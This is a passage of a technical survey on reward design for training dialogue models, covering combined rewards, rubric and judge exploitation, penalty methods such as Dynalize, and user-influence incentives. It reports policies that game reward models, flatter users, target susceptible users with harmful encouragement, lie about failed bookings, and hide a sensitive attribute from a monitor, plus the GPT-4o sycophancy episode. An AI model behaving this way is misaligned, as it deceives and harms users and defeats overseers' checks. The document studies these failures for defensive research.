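In *TAMTRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine learned and designed rewards to train a model that reads a long document in pieces and updates a written memory after each one. To score an update, they show a copy of the model only the relevant passages and measure the probability it assigns to the new memory text. They rescale this score to between 0 and 1 and multiply it by 1 if the final answer is correct or 0 if it is wrong.

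Adding the memory score and the answer score instead of multiplying them lowered the average result on seven reading benchmarks from 39.29 to 19.17 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 43.21 to 37.96 for one with 1.7 billion. With a sum, a perfect memory score and a wrong answer earn as much as a memory score of zero and a correct answer, whereas with a product the wrong answer earns nothing. These tasks have no human user, so the results are better evidence for the argument about incentives than for any prediction about dialogue.

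When the outcome is either 0 or 1, multiplying by it keeps the other rewards in successful conversations and removes them in failed ones. A good question in a failed conversation therefore receives no reward, as with Norm-ITPO.

Continuous outcome scores cause a different problem because some, such as Bradley-Terry scores, can be negative, and multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking of replies. If R = −2, a reply with a turn score of 0.9 gets a reward of −1.8, while a worse reply with a score of 0.3 gets −0.6. Developers therefore have to convert R to a positive scale first, and their choice of scale affects how much reward a good turn gets.

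### Setting a limit instead of a price

Some designed rewards express a requirement, such as a maximum rate of false promises. Developers can write the requirement as a constraint, where C is the cost of violations and d is the highest acceptable average:

maximise the average of R, subject to average C ≤ d

A common way to train on this is to use R − λC as the reward and adjust λ after each batch:

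λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average C − d))

Here η sets how quickly λ changes. While violations exceed the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for each violation. When violations fall below the limit, λ falls. Developers choose the limit, and training adjusts λ to the penalty weight needed to meet it.

*STEERDUPLEX* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to keep a policy close to its starting point. Its KL penalty has a target of 0.01 and an adjustable coefficient that can't fall below 0.02. Limits are also useful for judging a finished system. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of a sales agent with real shoppers, capped prohibited pressure tactics at 0.1% of turns and the rise in product returns at half a percentage point. The agent stayed within both limits. It used pressure tactics in 0.01% of turns, and the return rate was 4.0%, compared with 4.1% without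 an agent.

A limit on the average violation rate does not control where the violations occur. If the limit allows false promises in 1% of conversations, and 1% of customers are easy to mislead, the agent can mislead all of them and still comply. The agent also has no lasting incentive to reduce violations below the limit. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising until the penalty outweighs everything else.

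### Joint rewards in spoken dialogue

In September 2026, Tyagi and colleagues at Scale AI and the University of Maryland presented SteerDuplex, a spoken dialogue model that can listen and speak at the same time. It therefore has to decide when to answer, wait, continue or stop, as well as what to say. No single reward covers all of this. A reward for yielding to interruptions, for example, could give full credit to a model that stays silent. To prevent this, the researchers added a gate that gives credit for yielding only if the model was speaking before the user interrupted.

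To see what each reward encourages on its own, they trained separate models on four individual rewards and another on a joint reward that also covered safety, following instructions and interaction, which is how well the model handles two-way speech. They then sampled 96 outputs from each model.

| Training reward | Empty outputs out of 96 | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript quality | 47 | 0.055 |
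| Match to a requested speaking style | 41 | 0.000 |
| Audio quality | 41 | 0.000 |
| Promptness | 25 | 0.000 |
| Joint reward | 4 | 0.371 |

The model trained on promptness scored 0.67 on the promptness reward but zero for interaction. The model trained on the joint reward did far better, although four of its outputs were still empty. The comparison has no figure for the model before this training, so it doesn't show whether the individual rewards caused the empty outputs or just failed to prevent them. The joint reward also included a measure of interaction, which gave the model trained on it an advantage on the interaction score.

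For the main model, the researchers combined rewards for timing (weight 1), a judge's assessment of the transcript (0.75), and continuing to speak for at least four seconds (0.5). They normalised the rewards separately, as in GDPO, and rejected silent or distorted audio. In a second stage, they added a reward (weight 2) for continuing through background noise and brief listener feedback such as "mm-hm".

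Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct responses after an interruption from 72.5% to 82.5% and reduced the share of pauses in which the model wrongly started talking from 26.5% to 9%. But it also made the model too ready to give way in some situations. In simulated everyday tasks, the model stopped speaking while the other side was talking in 32.3% of its utterances, up from 23.6%.

Further training made this conflict worse. The reward for handling interruptions rose from 0.45 to 0.79. Meanwhile, the time the model kept speaking after listener feedback fell from 3.2 seconds to 2.0, below the 2.6 seconds before reinforcement learning. Normalising each reward separately puts the rewards on the same scale, but it can't maintain a behaviour once the rollouts no longer differ in that behaviour.

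## How policies exploit conversation scores, and penalties added in reply

Careful weighting doesn't help if one of the rewards gives credit for the wrong thing. A policy can learn to produce whatever tended to accompany good conversations in the training data, such as a cheerful farewell, without making the conversation good. Developers often respond by subtracting a penalty for the habit they notice. The most detailed studies of this problem use models that score one reply given the conversation so far, so they provide only indirect evidence about models that score a whole conversation at once.

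### Goodbyes that earn hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on users' heart reactions. Users add a heart by holding a finger on a reply and selecting it, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely associated with people still using the chatbot a week or two later.

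Their training data contained a million replies, each with up to ten turns of history and a label for whether it had received a heart. They oversampled replies with hearts so that these made up a tenth of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to predict the probability of a heart. To test the model, they used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with changes in heart reactions in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, but none of those versions had been trained directly on the heart score.

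Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy were then trained with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), differing only in the weight on the heart score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on heart score | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
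| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on heart reactions made the chatbot more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The training also made the chatbot end conversations. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes answered gibberish by wishing the user a fantastic day, and repeated this after every further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

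The additional farewells explain little of the rise in hearts. Even if the word "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, they would account for only about a fourteenth of the increase at a weight of 0.3. The warmer tone probably accounts for more. A developer who looked only at the live test would have picked the most heavily optimised version. The researchers discovered the frequent farewells by reading replies.

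Counting hearts per reply also favours short conversations. If users give at most one heart, when they leave, a chatbot that halves the number of replies doubles its hearts per reply without pleasing anyone more. A reward for accuracy at every turn creates the opposite incentive, to prolong conversations. The heart score for a goodbye leaves out any help that later replies would have provided. A whole-conversation score could count this loss if its raters marked down conversations that ended too soon.

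Han and colleagues suggest optimising the heart score subject to a constraint that the helpfulness score stays high, instead of adding the two. They expect the helpfulness model to give an acceptable score to a goodbye when the user is about to leave, but not to a string of goodbyes. The constraint would work much like a gate. It depends on the helpfulness model giving a premature goodbye a clearly low score, which is less certain when the user has only typed "ok". They left this approach for future work and used a lower weight instead. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still almost tripled.

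### Padding a guess at what someone will say next

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to write the next line in everyday two-person conversations, much as a user simulator does. An LLM judge compared each generated line with what the person actually said, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information in the real line.

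The researchers had checked these criteria beforehand. On 50 samples, scores from a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated above 0.5 with human ratings for both criteria. The cheaper judge used in training agreed with Claude to a similar degree. They dropped two other criteria, for style and intention, because even Claude's scores matched human ratings poorly.

The table compares training on the judge's score with training that raises the probability of the real lines. For the last column, two people chose between each model's line and the real one, without knowing which was which.

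| Training | Judge's score (out of 2) | Average log-probability of real lines | Wins against real lines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | −3.56 | 36.5 |
| Judge's score | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning first | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0 |
| Real lines | | −1.72 | 47.25 |
| Real lines, with reasoning first | | −1.24 | 49.75 |

The log-probabilities alone would be weak evidence, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's writing less varied and can make any particular line less likely. But the human comparison supports the same conclusion, and neither policy trained on the judge's score won once. Letting the model reason first raised the judge's score further and made the predictions worse.

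These policies wrote long monologues, repeated recent turns word for word, reaffirmed details and asked needless clarifying questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets. The criterion for complete information partly explains this, because a line that covers many possibilities is more likely to include what the person really said, and the criterion doesn't penalize the extra content. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to other exploits. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but it was too expensive to use as the training judge.

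### Rubrics as points to collect

Rubrics with detailed criteria leave less to a judge's taste, but policies exploit them too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished exploitation caused by the judge's errors from exploitation caused by omissions in the rubric.

One study measured judge errors by training policies to answer medical and science questions, then having three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as marking a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only half of a two-part requirement or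 only mentioned the right general topic.

The better judge didn't solve the second problem. With the rubric, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to accuracy or things it should avoid. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was wrong.

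Policies can exploit a score more easily when it sums its criteria, because easy additions to an answer can make up for missing the main decision. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on summed medical criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In general dialogue, however, two judges who saw no rubric still preferred the trained policy to the original.

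Policies find some weaknesses much sooner than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a chosen feature. The policy exploited them in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following task, exploitation began after 116 training steps when the rewarded feature was certain words, 301 when it was a format and 478 when it was self-praise. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Self-praise also appears without a planted bonus. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge could give those answers high scores.

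One remedy is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt, so the policy can't count on a particular trick earning credit at every step. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for a policy trained on all the criteria fell 21.5 points from its peak while the training judge's score kept rising. With about half the criteria removed at each step, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points.

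### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize, which Baldo and colleagues at the health company Sword Health and several research institutions presented in October 2026, keeps a learned preference score and adds penalties as new habits appear. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a similar precedent is DR Tulu, which keeps adding negative rules to a rubric. Dynalize works as follows:

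1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and the rules already in force. Labels show which replies training is about to reinforce.
2. The model looks for undesirable habits in the reinforced replies and describes them as rules. It has to find a habit in replies to at least two prompts. After a check for duplicates, at most one new rule takes effect.
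3. A smaller model, acting as judge, checks every new reply against all active rules, and the training software subtracts a penalty for each one that applies.
4. The software drops a rule once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

The reward for reply y after history x is

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ × Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the learned score, hⱼ is 1 if rule j applies and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. The large model writes rules in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

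In the main experiment, a policy wrote the next reply in counselling conversations, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored each reply. The outside test was MindEval, in which the policy talks to simulated patients for ten turns and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

| Training | Best MindEval score | Average MindEval score, steps 150–200 | Average learned score, steps 150–200 |
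|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |

Late in training, the reward model gave the two policies nearly equal scores. The difference of 0.08 corresponds to a prediction that psychologists would prefer the worse policy's replies about 52% of the time.

A developer could have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point gap on MindEval by stopping the first run at its best point. Finding that point would have required an outside test, because the learned score kept rising. Dynalize also reached a higher peak, so it did more than prevent the decline. Its score for natural, unformulaic replies rose the most, from 2.52 to 3.66, while scores on the other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35. The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. Two other judges confirmed the gap, at 0.46 and 0.64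 points by the end, but they rated the same conversations, in which GLM 5.2 played the patients.

With the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a rule that explicitly covered this habit took effect. By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of replies broke at least one of the twenty rules Dynalize had generated, and the average reply broke more than four. With penalties, the average reply broke fewer than two.

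In one conversation, a patient answered that their irritation had taken over. The policy trained on the reward model alone generated a reply that opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week and offered three techniques to try. The policy trained with penalties generated a question about what that had looked like.

Baldo and colleagues found similar habits in creative writing. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Such habits also appeared in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the online forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

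### When the policy has to continue its own conversation

Training a policy to write one reply to someone else's conversation doesn't expose it to the effect of repeating itself. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained a policy over several turns. Each rollout began with a recorded conversation, which the policy continued with a simulated patient, writing up to four replies. If the policy kept opening with "Okay", the conversation history given to the reward model now included the earlier instances.

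The reward model still scored each reply separately, given the conversation up to that point, and the reward for the rollout was the average of those scores. All the policy's replies in the rollout then received the same advantage. Averaging avoids rewarding a conversation just for having more turns. But the reward model had learned from the psychologists' comparisons to judge the next reply, and had no direct training on whether a whole conversation went well.

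The extra turns didn't prevent reward hacking. With the reward model alone, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. With Dynalize, MindEval scores stayed high. Some of Dynalize's 13 rules covered the same habits as before, including asking several questions in one reply and phrasing questions as a choice between two options. Others covered how the conversation progressed, such as retelling what the patient had already said or asking, before finishing, whether there was anything else to discuss.

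The multi-turn version deducts 0.5 once for each rule broken, however many replies break it, so a habit that lowers the reward when used once can raise it when repeated. Suppose a habit that breaks one rule adds 0.8 to the learned score of any reply that contains it. Using it in one of four replies raises the average by 0.2, for a net loss of 0.3 after the penalty. Using it in all four raises the average by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.3. Deducting 0.5 from the rollout's reward for every reply with the habit would remove this incentive, since the penalty for using it in all four would then be 2 points. The MindEval results suggest that the single deduction did little harm in this run.

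### Correcting the reward model instead

Developers could also use the discovered habits to repair the reward model, as Baldo and colleagues tried with about 15,000 corrective pairs. The preferred reply in each pair had to avoid the habits and score in the top quarter under the original model. Accuracy on held-out preferences rose by only 0.13 percentage points.

A policy trained on the new model still exploited it, and adding Dynalize again helped. The new model's accuracy barely changed, but that alone doesn't rule out a useful correction, because ordinary test pairs may rarely differ mainly in these habits.

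Baldo and colleagues describe the habits they found with the new model as mostly different from the earlier ones, and some clearly were. For example, one rule targeted replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that showed no warmth and didn't refer to what the patient had said. Many of the original rules had targeted long-winded replies, so the corrective pairs may have taught the model to prefer short ones too strongly. Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in reward models whose developers had tried to remove a bias towards length.

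However, at least six of the fifteen new rules closely resemble old ones, including those against stacked questions, restating the patient's words and explaining why a technique works. The retraining therefore seems to have opened up new exploits without fully closing the old ones.

### What penalties cannot do

Dynalize can penalise a habit only after the policy has shown it in several replies. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what happens when developers block an exploit from the start. Their policy solved maths problems, and an LLM judge checked the answers. Some judges accepted worthless responses, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted examples of these in the policy's earlier training and predicted which one it would exploit first from

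exposure = N × p × f

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share that contain the trick and f is how often the judge accepts it. If 4% of 256 responses are a lone bracket and the judge accepts 63% of these, the trick earns about six rewards per step. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in only six.

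In two repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used an exact rule to reject the trick that had prevailed in the original runs. The policy began exploiting a different trick only 10 and 20 training steps later than in the original runs. The experiment used a small model and tricks far cruder than those in counselling, but its detector was more reliable than a judge applying a written description. Calculating exposure could tell developers which known tricks to block before training, but it can't identify new ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues instead train a separate policy to search for weaknesses in the reward model (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, 2026). An auditor learns to recognise these weaknesses from the reward model's internal vectors, and later reduces the reward of suspicious responses.

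A penalty also has to outweigh the reward gained from the behavior it targets. Under Dynalize's formula, a habit that adds 0.7 to the learned score still gains 0.2 after a single penalty. In the programming tasks in *hacktrace* (2026), a solution earns 1 for passing the visible tests and loses up to λ if a monitor detects cheating. If λ is 1 or less, a solution caught cheating can still score at least as well as an honest failure. At λ = 1, cheating remained at 30–39% after 120 training steps. With a larger model and λ = 10, it fell to 4.0% of passing solutions, compared with 95.9% without a penalty.

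Flat penalties can work well when detection is reliable. In another programming experiment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), they reduced the rate of hacking to below 20% while the true reward kept improving, and larger penalties reduced hacking further. But tests can expose cheating in programming, while a counselling judge has to decide whether a reply restates or reassures too much, and its mistakes do more harm when the penalty is large.

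Overlapping rules can accidentally increase a penalty. Despite a check for duplicates, five of the original twenty counselling rules concerned unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques. A reply that breaks two of them while both are active loses a full point. Counsellors also have good reasons to explain an exercise or repeat back what a patient has said. The rules describe excessive versions of these habits, but one language model classified them as undesirable and another determined when a reply went too far. Both models' outputs can override the preferences of the psychologists whose choices trained the reward model.

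The judge also assesses each reply using only that reply and the conversation before it, but a habit such as opening with "Okay" is a problem only when it is widespread. A rule applied to one reply at a time gives the same penalty whether the habit is rare or common. Measuring how often the habit occurs across the whole batch, and penalising it only above a set share, would fit the problem better.

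The policy can also exploit the penalties. In *hacktrace*, a policy evaded a detector based on word frequencies by changing its wording. A counselling policy could similarly replace "Okay" with an opening that the rule doesn't mention. Dropping inactive rules is also risky, because a habit can return once its penalty is gone. In creative writing, Dynalize introduced a rule against excessive length at step 25 and had to bring it back at step 45.

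A policy can also keep a penalised habit and make up the loss elsewhere, since Dynalize subtracts penalties from the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits this by grouping related criteria and giving each group a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care. If the clause applies, the answer gets no credit for that group, whatever else it contains, though it can still make up the loss with credit from other groups. The method raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

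## Rewards that pay for influencing the user

Penalties like Dynalize's target habits in the policy's text. But the user also changes during a conversation, and when later turns count towards the reward, the policy can increase its reward by changing the user. Someone who has come to trust the assistant or share its opinions will probably rate later replies more generously. If replies that gain the user's trust or agreement tend to come before higher rewards, credit assignment makes those replies more probable, just as it does with a useful question about the budget. The tutoring policy that pushed students towards one learning style influenced a classifier in a similar way.

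### Who does the judging

Carroll, Foote and colleagues added this possibility to the usual formalism in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Alongside the ordinary state, they track the user's beliefs, preferences and emotions, which determine how the user would evaluate a reply at that moment. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them, so showing him one is worth −100. This turns him into a believer, and from then on each one is worth +100. For simplicity, let showing him nothing be worth 0. The total for showing him one every turn depends on which Bob does the judging:

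| Who judges each turn | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that turn | −100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −200 | −300 |

If Bob rates each turn as it happens, converting him increases the total reward from the third turn onwards. With discounting, it does so in a long enough conversation whenever γ is above 0.5. If only his final opinion counts, converting him increases the reward immediately, because he has already changed when he gives the score. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary training on human feedback similar to this last case, since people judge the text after reading it, and reading it can affect their judgement.

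Using Bob's original preferences avoids the problem here. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the developers record his preferences, the best policy keeps him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

Shortening the horizon doesn't always help either. Clickbait gets a reward at once and loses the user's trust later, so training a system only on the next click doesn't discourage it. A longer horizon can capture that loss of trust, but it also gives the system time to make up for the reward it initially loses by changing someone like Bob.

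### Teaching and flattery can end the same way

Users often want to be influenced. A student hopes to leave a lesson with different beliefs, and a person in counselling may want different habits. If Bob had learned to love difficult music instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, but most people would approve. The mathematics therefore can't determine which influence is acceptable.

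Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious test, which accepts a policy only if, under every set of preferences the user could come to have, the user would prefer it to having no system. The policy in the example of Bob's conspiracy theories fails this test. But the test can be so strict that only doing nothing passes, and it would also reject lessons that a student dreads beforehand and values afterwards.

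A conversation reward model usually learns from an outside judge, and the conversation may not have changed that judge's opinions. But the judge still relies partly on what the user writes. Suppose two conversations end with "That makes so much sense, thank you." In one, a student has understood fractions, and in the other, the assistant has convinced someone that a colleague is plotting against them. The judge can check the fractions, but the transcript may not show what the colleague intends.

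Real conversations contain many claims of this second kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude by "disempowerment potential", which includes whether replies could distort a user's view of reality. The potential for such distortion was severe in 0.076% of conversations. Where it was moderate or severe, the distortion most often concerned what other people thought or felt, and it usually arose because the assistant validated what the user already believed.

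They also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their own values or judgement, often with signs of regret. A rating can therefore reflect a harm that the user has noticed, but a false belief that the user hasn't noticed may raise the rating. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users.

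A preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did better than these raw ratings. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, it did not much change how often disempowering replies occurred. This fits *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original policy's high-scoring replies. The preference model scored single replies, so the result doesn't show how a conversation reward model would behave.

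Experiments with people support the concern about ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussed interpersonal conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

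### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

In November 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a policy learns when users reward harmful replies (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and give the ratings. In each round, the policy held conversations, the software labelled those with especially high or low ratings, and an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) made the highly rated kind more probable and the poorly rated kind less probable. KTO suits thumbs-up data because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message.

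| Setting | User's situation | What the policy learned | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it | 1 |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success or discourage the booking | 2 |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks | 2 |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion | 1 |

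The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers trained several Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

They then made most of the therapy users respond badly to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the policy learned to encourage those users and behave appropriately with the rest. If encouragement raises the rating by 1 for these users and lowers it by 1 for everyone else, encouraging everyone lowers the average by 0.96, while encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.02. Targeting is the best policy, but it barely changes the average rating. The background text described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but targeting also emerged without that description.

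Neither of the two main remedies was reliable:

- *Safety data.* The researchers mixed in examples from public safety datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful policy look safe.
- *Judges.* GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and removed those it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the judge to recognise.

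With 2% of users susceptible, the trained policy scored no differently from the original model on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which don't include the cues that triggered the behaviour. When the researchers had a trained policy write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so reading the reasoning isn't a dependable check either.

These experiments give good evidence of targeting but weak evidence about long conversations. Most of the evidence comes from conversations of one or two turns, and exploratory runs of up to ten turns were too unstable to show significantly more harm. In the therapy and politics settings, the harmful reply got its reward immediately. Only the advice setting clearly depended on a later reward, because simulated users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly.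 Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the set-up is unrealistic.

### What tests with people add

Williams and colleagues had no real users, so for evidence from people they cited another study, in which training on human feedback appeared to make models more convincing without making them more correct. That evidence has since weakened. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had also worked on the targeting experiments, re-examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

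In its question-answering task, a policy answered questions about a story. The software cut the stories so short that about 87% of examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer, and the reward model received none of the story, so the policy had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They re-ran only one of the study's settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on users' own feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they distinguish it from training on paid annotators' feedback.

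*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) examined the effects of manipulative replies, not whether training produces them. Appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects, some of which remained a week later. Susceptibility also varied with the wording and the context. The therapy experiment's fixed division between susceptible and other users may therefore be too simple, since the same person could be easier to influence on some subjects than on others.

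### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem in a live product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a statement of 29 April, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time.

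OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company trains its models on several reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

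As with the summed rewards in MO-GRPO, a new reward can have this effect even if nobody lowers the weight on the old one. OpenAI's account doesn't give its algorithm or weights, so it doesn't show whether this is what happened.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it, as one would expect if it was sycophantic. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

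Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the live tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some releases, let volunteers try the model early.

The episode involved a mixture of reward signals and is not evidence about a conversation reward model. OpenAI described rating responses to prompts and didn't mention a learned score for whole conversations. It also presented its explanation as an early assessment and reported no training run without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence of how much user feedback contributes, because its policies differed only in the weight given to that feedback.

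### Approval instead of later rewards

One way to remove the incentive is to stop later rewards from reaching earlier replies. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this and replace the missing foresight with an overseer's opinion. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each reply, the policy maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

where r is the immediate reward and the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the reply will help later on. The overseer can be a person or a model, and gives the approval without seeing what actually follows.

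In the trip-planning example, planning at once has an immediate reward of 0.8 and asking about the budget has 0.4. An overseer who expects the question to lead to a better plan might add 0.6 to the reward for asking, for a total of 1.0. If the policy flatters the user in its first reply and the user then rates the fifth reply more generously, the first reply gets no credit for that extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce flattery as a way to raise later ratings.

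The drawback is that the policy learns only strategies whose value the overseer recognises. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a mistake to top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In ordinary chat the loss may be small, because an overseer can easily approve of a question about a budget. It could be larger in tutoring or negotiation, where a strange opening sometimes works for reasons that only become clear later.

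They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, none of which was open dialogue:

| Task | What ordinary training learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write tests so simple that bad code passes | To write better code, despite a lower measured reward |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | To hint at nationality through the wording | To decide without using nationality |
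| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in a second block | To push in one block |

The first two tasks have only two steps, and the third is a simple grid. They show that the method can remove an incentive that spans several steps, but they don't show how well an overseer can judge which replies will help a person later.

The overseer's independence is essential. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decision a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The policy learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the hacking returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) revisits this problem in the grid environment and notes that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again as approval comes to depend fully on outcomes. CollabLLM's multiturn-aware rewards, which are based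 on simulated turns after a reply, come close to that full dependence, so by Farquhar and colleagues' reasoning they would give up most of MONA's protection.

MONA also leaves in place any reward for a single flattering reply. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model trained with MONA would still be rewarded for encouraging a therapy user or agreeing with an extreme opinion. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with better oversight of single replies. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in them.

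### Ratings given in hindsight

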